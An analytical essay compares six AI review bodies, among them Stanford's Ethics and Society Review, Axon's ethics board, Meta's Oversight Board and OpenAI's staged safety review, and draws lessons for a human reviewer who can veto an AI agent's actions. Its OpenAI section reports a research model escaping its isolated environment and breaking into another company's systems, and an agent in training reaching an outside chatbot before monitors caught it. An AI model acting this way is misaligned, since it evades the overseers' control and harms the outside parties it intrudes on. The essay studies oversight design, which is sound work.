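Much AI research involves no human subjects, so IRBs do not review it. In 2020, Stanford University created the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider the harm such research might do to society. Researchers take part because the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) does not release their grants until they have completed the review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) reported on the ESR's first year.

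Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal describing the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explaining how the project's design will reduce them. HAI judges the proposals on merit first and sends the ESR only those it wants to fund. At least two faculty members read each one and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. The panel recommends some proposals immediately and asks other teams to respond to its comments. HAI makes the final decision.

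The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year and asked 16 teams to respond. It eventually supported all 41, although at least one member had wanted to veto several. Refusals on ethical grounds are also rare at AI conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, rejected one paper for ethical reasons in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026).

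One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that employers might use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the researchers explained how they would protect the study's data but did not address what an employer might do later. They finally agreed to describe the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This was a real but modest change, since an employer could ignore the papers.

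Researchers from 23 of the 35 smaller projects answered a survey. All said they would submit to the ESR again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. If it had influenced none of the 12 projects that did not answer, the share across all 35 would be about 38 percent. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, though six more expected the review to shape their work. One said the panel's comments came too late because the team had already collected its data.

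Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had no measure of the researchers' attitudes before the review, and that a few researchers had applied for the grant because of the review. The survey also covered the researchers' plans, so it could not show whether the finished projects did less harm.

By November 2024, the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80 percent of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. These figures only count concerns, and nobody appears to have followed the projects to find out whether the feared harms occurred or the remedies worked.

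The hold on the grant would work well for agents, because software can hold a drafted action in the same way. It would be stronger than Stanford's hold, since a researcher can look for another funder. The design of the statement is also worth copying. In early versions, researchers often named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the ESR began to require a plan for reducing it. An agent that proposes to cancel the antidote order should likewise have to state where the hospital would get the drug in an emergency, not just how rarely anyone needs it.

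The reviewers at Stanford also learned from the people they reviewed. They asked one team how it would share its findings on sea levels with nearby Indigenous communities, but dropped the question when a researcher explained that living near an ice sheet did not expose those communities to greater changes in sea level. A reviewer who had to decide on an agent's action after a single reading could not correct such a mistake.

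Most of the researchers interviewed thought the ESR should be able to reject an especially harmful proposal, but one doubted that it had earned the authority. The researcher argued that an IRB would be in serious trouble if it approved too many harmful experiments, while the ESR would not. The same objection applies to a reviewer who can veto an agent's actions but is not held accountable for bad approvals.

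### Google and Axon: boards that could only advise

On 26 March 2019, Google announced an external council of eight people to discuss problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included a philosopher, a former diplomat and the founder of a drone company. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google said it planned four meetings that year and a public report. The council was to make recommendations, Reuters reported in *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), but had no power to stop a product.

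Google's AI ethics council apparently never carried out a review. Thousands of Google employees signed a letter demanding the removal of council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Another member resigned. On 4 April, Google added a note to its original announcement saying it was ending the council.

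The dispute was about who should judge, so it does not show how well the council would have judged. It suggests that a hospital's staff and patients would need to accept the members of a review panel before the panel considered a hard case. It also shows how easily a company can end a review that exists only because the company wants it.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had a board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board too could only advise, but for several years the company often listened. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), members credited the board with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting Axon to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media.

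In spring 2022, after more than a year of study, Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would have used Taser-armed drones only where one might save an officer from having to fire a gun. On 2 June, nine days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to AI surveillance. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's chair, Barry Friedman, described begging the chief executive to consult the board before going public, as its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June.

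Axon then paused the project. But in April 2023 it said it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought a company that makes drones for police and military use. In September it told The Markup that the Taser drone was still at an early stage and not for sale. An Axon executive led the advisory council that replaced the board.

The resignations from Axon's board achieved more than the vote had, at least for a while. But members can resign only once, and a reviewer of agent actions might receive another doubtful order the same afternoon. Axon had also asked the board about one plan and then announced another. No software check prevented its chief executive from doing this, but software can prevent an AI agent from making a similar switch by tying each approval to the exact action that runs.

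### Meta: binding decisions, usually after the fact

Meta's Oversight Board rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) found in *How to design an AI ethics board* that it was the only ethics board that could make binding decisions in practice. Of the cases discussed here, it is also the furthest from AI development, because its members judge what people post and how the company moderates it.

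Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, to which it commits money several years in advance. The trust pays for a separate company that hires the board's members. Meta appoints the trustees, who appoint the members. In 2023, the board had 22 part-time members and an annual budget of $20 million. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew twice, and decide cases by a majority of those present.

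The best-known test of Facebook's Oversight Board came in 2021, when it reviewed Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not leave it open-ended, and Facebook then set it at two years. The company changed a decision that mattered to it, although Trump had already been off the platform for four months when the board ruled.

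That delay is typical, because the board usually takes up a case after Meta has decided whether to remove a post. A late ruling can restore a post, but it could not help a patient who had already died for lack of an antidote. Such a board would therefore be better suited to hearing appeals and setting precedents than to conducting the first review of an irreversible action.

Even a binding decision depends on the company's cooperation. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board cannot physically force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of disobedience is liability for breach of contract. A reviewer of agent actions could have more control if the agent had no credentials to carry out an action the reviewer had refused.

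### Microsoft and OpenAI: reviews inside the company

Microsoft requires that its Office of Responsible AI be told about what it calls sensitive uses of AI, and these projects go through extra review. The company's submission to the OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, defines sensitive uses as those that could significantly affect people or society, for example by affecting life opportunities, physical safety or human rights.

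The office's sensitive uses team advises product teams directly, and its cases from healthcare and the sciences grew notably in 2024. Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) reports that the company's wider reviews in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of Phi, its own model family. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that Microsoft has also said it declined to build some applications.

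One of the decisions Microsoft has described concerned a memory feature that went through sensitive use review before release. Microsoft presents this as an example of how to release such a feature safely, but case studies of released products cannot show how often reviewers refused a release. To judge the programme, an outsider would need the number of cases, the share that reviewers refused or changed, and how often managers overruled them.

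The definition would be useful for setting review tiers because it depends on a system's effects. Cancelling the antidote order could affect physical safety, so it would qualify. Someone would still have to notice that it did, and a team that thought of its agent as a tool for saving money on supplies might never report it. Microsoft's reviewers also work for the company whose products they review, so they are more like a hospital's own safety officer than an independent reviewer.

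OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold the release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions made at each stage, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The committee is further from the staff who build the models, but both bodies are part of OpenAI's structure, so neither is disinterested in the sense the proposal requires.

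OpenAI tightened its rules after a research model escaped its isolated environment in July and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, so it was willing to accept a delay after something had gone wrong. A harder test for the new review would be a model that had caused no incident and that a competitor was about to match.

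Outsiders now have a part in the process. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before the rules, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Good outside evidence would make a bad decision harder to defend, but assessing a model is different from deciding whether it moves to the next stage.

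OpenAI's rules are most useful to the proposal as an example of combining two kinds of review. A model released to staff gains access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Employees who use it through Codex must generally keep Auto-review on, so OpenAI reviews the model once and then reviews many of its actions as they arise. A hospital could do the same with its purchasing agent and repeat the first review whenever the supplier changes the underlying model.

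### Schuett's design choices and the six cases

Schuett and colleagues break the design of a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision-making process, and resources. They recommend no single design but expect some options to work better than others. The cases support some of these expectations and complicate others.

| Board | Legal form | Power | What happened when tested |
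|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's ESR | Faculty panel within the university | Delays a grant, but the funder decides | Supported all 41 proposals, after asking 16 teams to respond |
| Google's council | Outsiders appointed by the company | Advice | Google dissolved it after nine days |
| Axon's board | Outsiders appointed and paid by the company | Advice | Axon bypassed it, then paused the plan when members resigned |
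| Meta's Oversight Board | Separate company funded through a trust | Binding on content | Facebook put a limit on an open-ended suspension |
| Microsoft's sensitive uses team | Company staff | Extra steps for reported projects | Microsoft says it declined some applications |
| OpenAI's safety review | Internal, overseen by a committee of the Foundation's board | Required before each new stage | Too new to judge |

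**Legal form.** Schuett and colleagues expect a board that is a separate legal entity to be more independent, mainly because the company's internal incentives would affect it less. Its contract with the company can also make its decisions binding. They expect few companies to agree to such a board, and only Meta has one. Google's council, which the company called external, had outside members but was not a separate legal entity. An internal board gets information more easily, which matters when a reviewer needs to know what is in the pharmacy's stockroom. A hospital could get some of both advantages by giving an outside reviewer direct access to its stock records.

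Schuett and colleagues argue that companies should take particular care over the first appointments to an ethics board, and will often need a special committee to make them. Google's failure supports this advice. Axon's experience fits it less well, because Axon chose its board's members directly and most of them still voted against the company. They were probably freer to do so because they had careers elsewhere. A toxicologist who reviewed agent actions for a few hours a week would have the same protection, though a hospital would need several to keep one always on call.

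**Powers.** Schuett and colleagues think binding decisions would probably make a board more effective. But Axon followed much of its board's advice without being required to. Advice seems to have worked until the chief executive wanted a product enough to go ahead without the board's approval. The proposed veto is meant for that situation, so years of good cooperation would be weak evidence that a hospital could do without a veto.

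Procedure can limit a board's power as much as its charter does. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between, but the company took nine days to respond to a school shooting with a product announcement. Meta's board normally gives eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person, but can call a remote one with two days' notice. Even two days would be too slow for many purchasing decisions, so the software has to hold the action until the board can review it.

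Axon paid each board member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended, or $15,000 for a member who attended both meetings. Meta's budget came to about $900,000 per member, including staff and other costs. That money pays for investigation, and because Meta provides it in advance, the company has a harder time punishing the board for an unwelcome ruling. Axon paid its members directly, but they were still willing to give up the money. Information may have mattered more than funding, since Axon's members had a year to study the small trial but no formal chance to examine the plan that replaced it.

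### What the boards that changed decisions had in common

Stanford's board could withhold grants that researchers wanted, and Meta had agreed in advance to carry out its board's rulings on posts. Axon's board had no comparable power, but it worked with the company early enough to influence products before they reached customers, and it could embarrass the company by speaking publicly. All three boards could therefore create consequences for ignoring them, although at Axon these came too late to prevent the announcement.

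Six cases are too few to show which of these features mattered. Only Meta's board has a separate legal entity, several years of advance funding and binding rulings, so nobody can separate their effects. It also decides about individual posts, where accepting a ruling hurts a company less than abandoning a product would. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without their boards. Axon, for example, might have kept facial recognition off its cameras anyway for fear of bad publicity.

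The public record is also skewed toward failures, because nine people resigning at once is more likely to make the news than a committee quietly improving a product. Schuett and colleagues mention that an internal committee at Google DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but few people outside the company will have heard of the committee. Even if 38 out of 40 corporate ethics boards did useful work, the best-known examples might still be Google's and Axon's.

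Reports of success have the opposite bias, because they mostly come from people with a reason to think well of the board. The people who run Stanford's ESR reported its figures, the members who resigned from Axon's board reported its early successes, and Microsoft reported its own refusals. The two biases may not cancel out, because journalists miss successes that attract no attention, and companies have little reason to report cases where a board approved something harmful and nobody outside found out.
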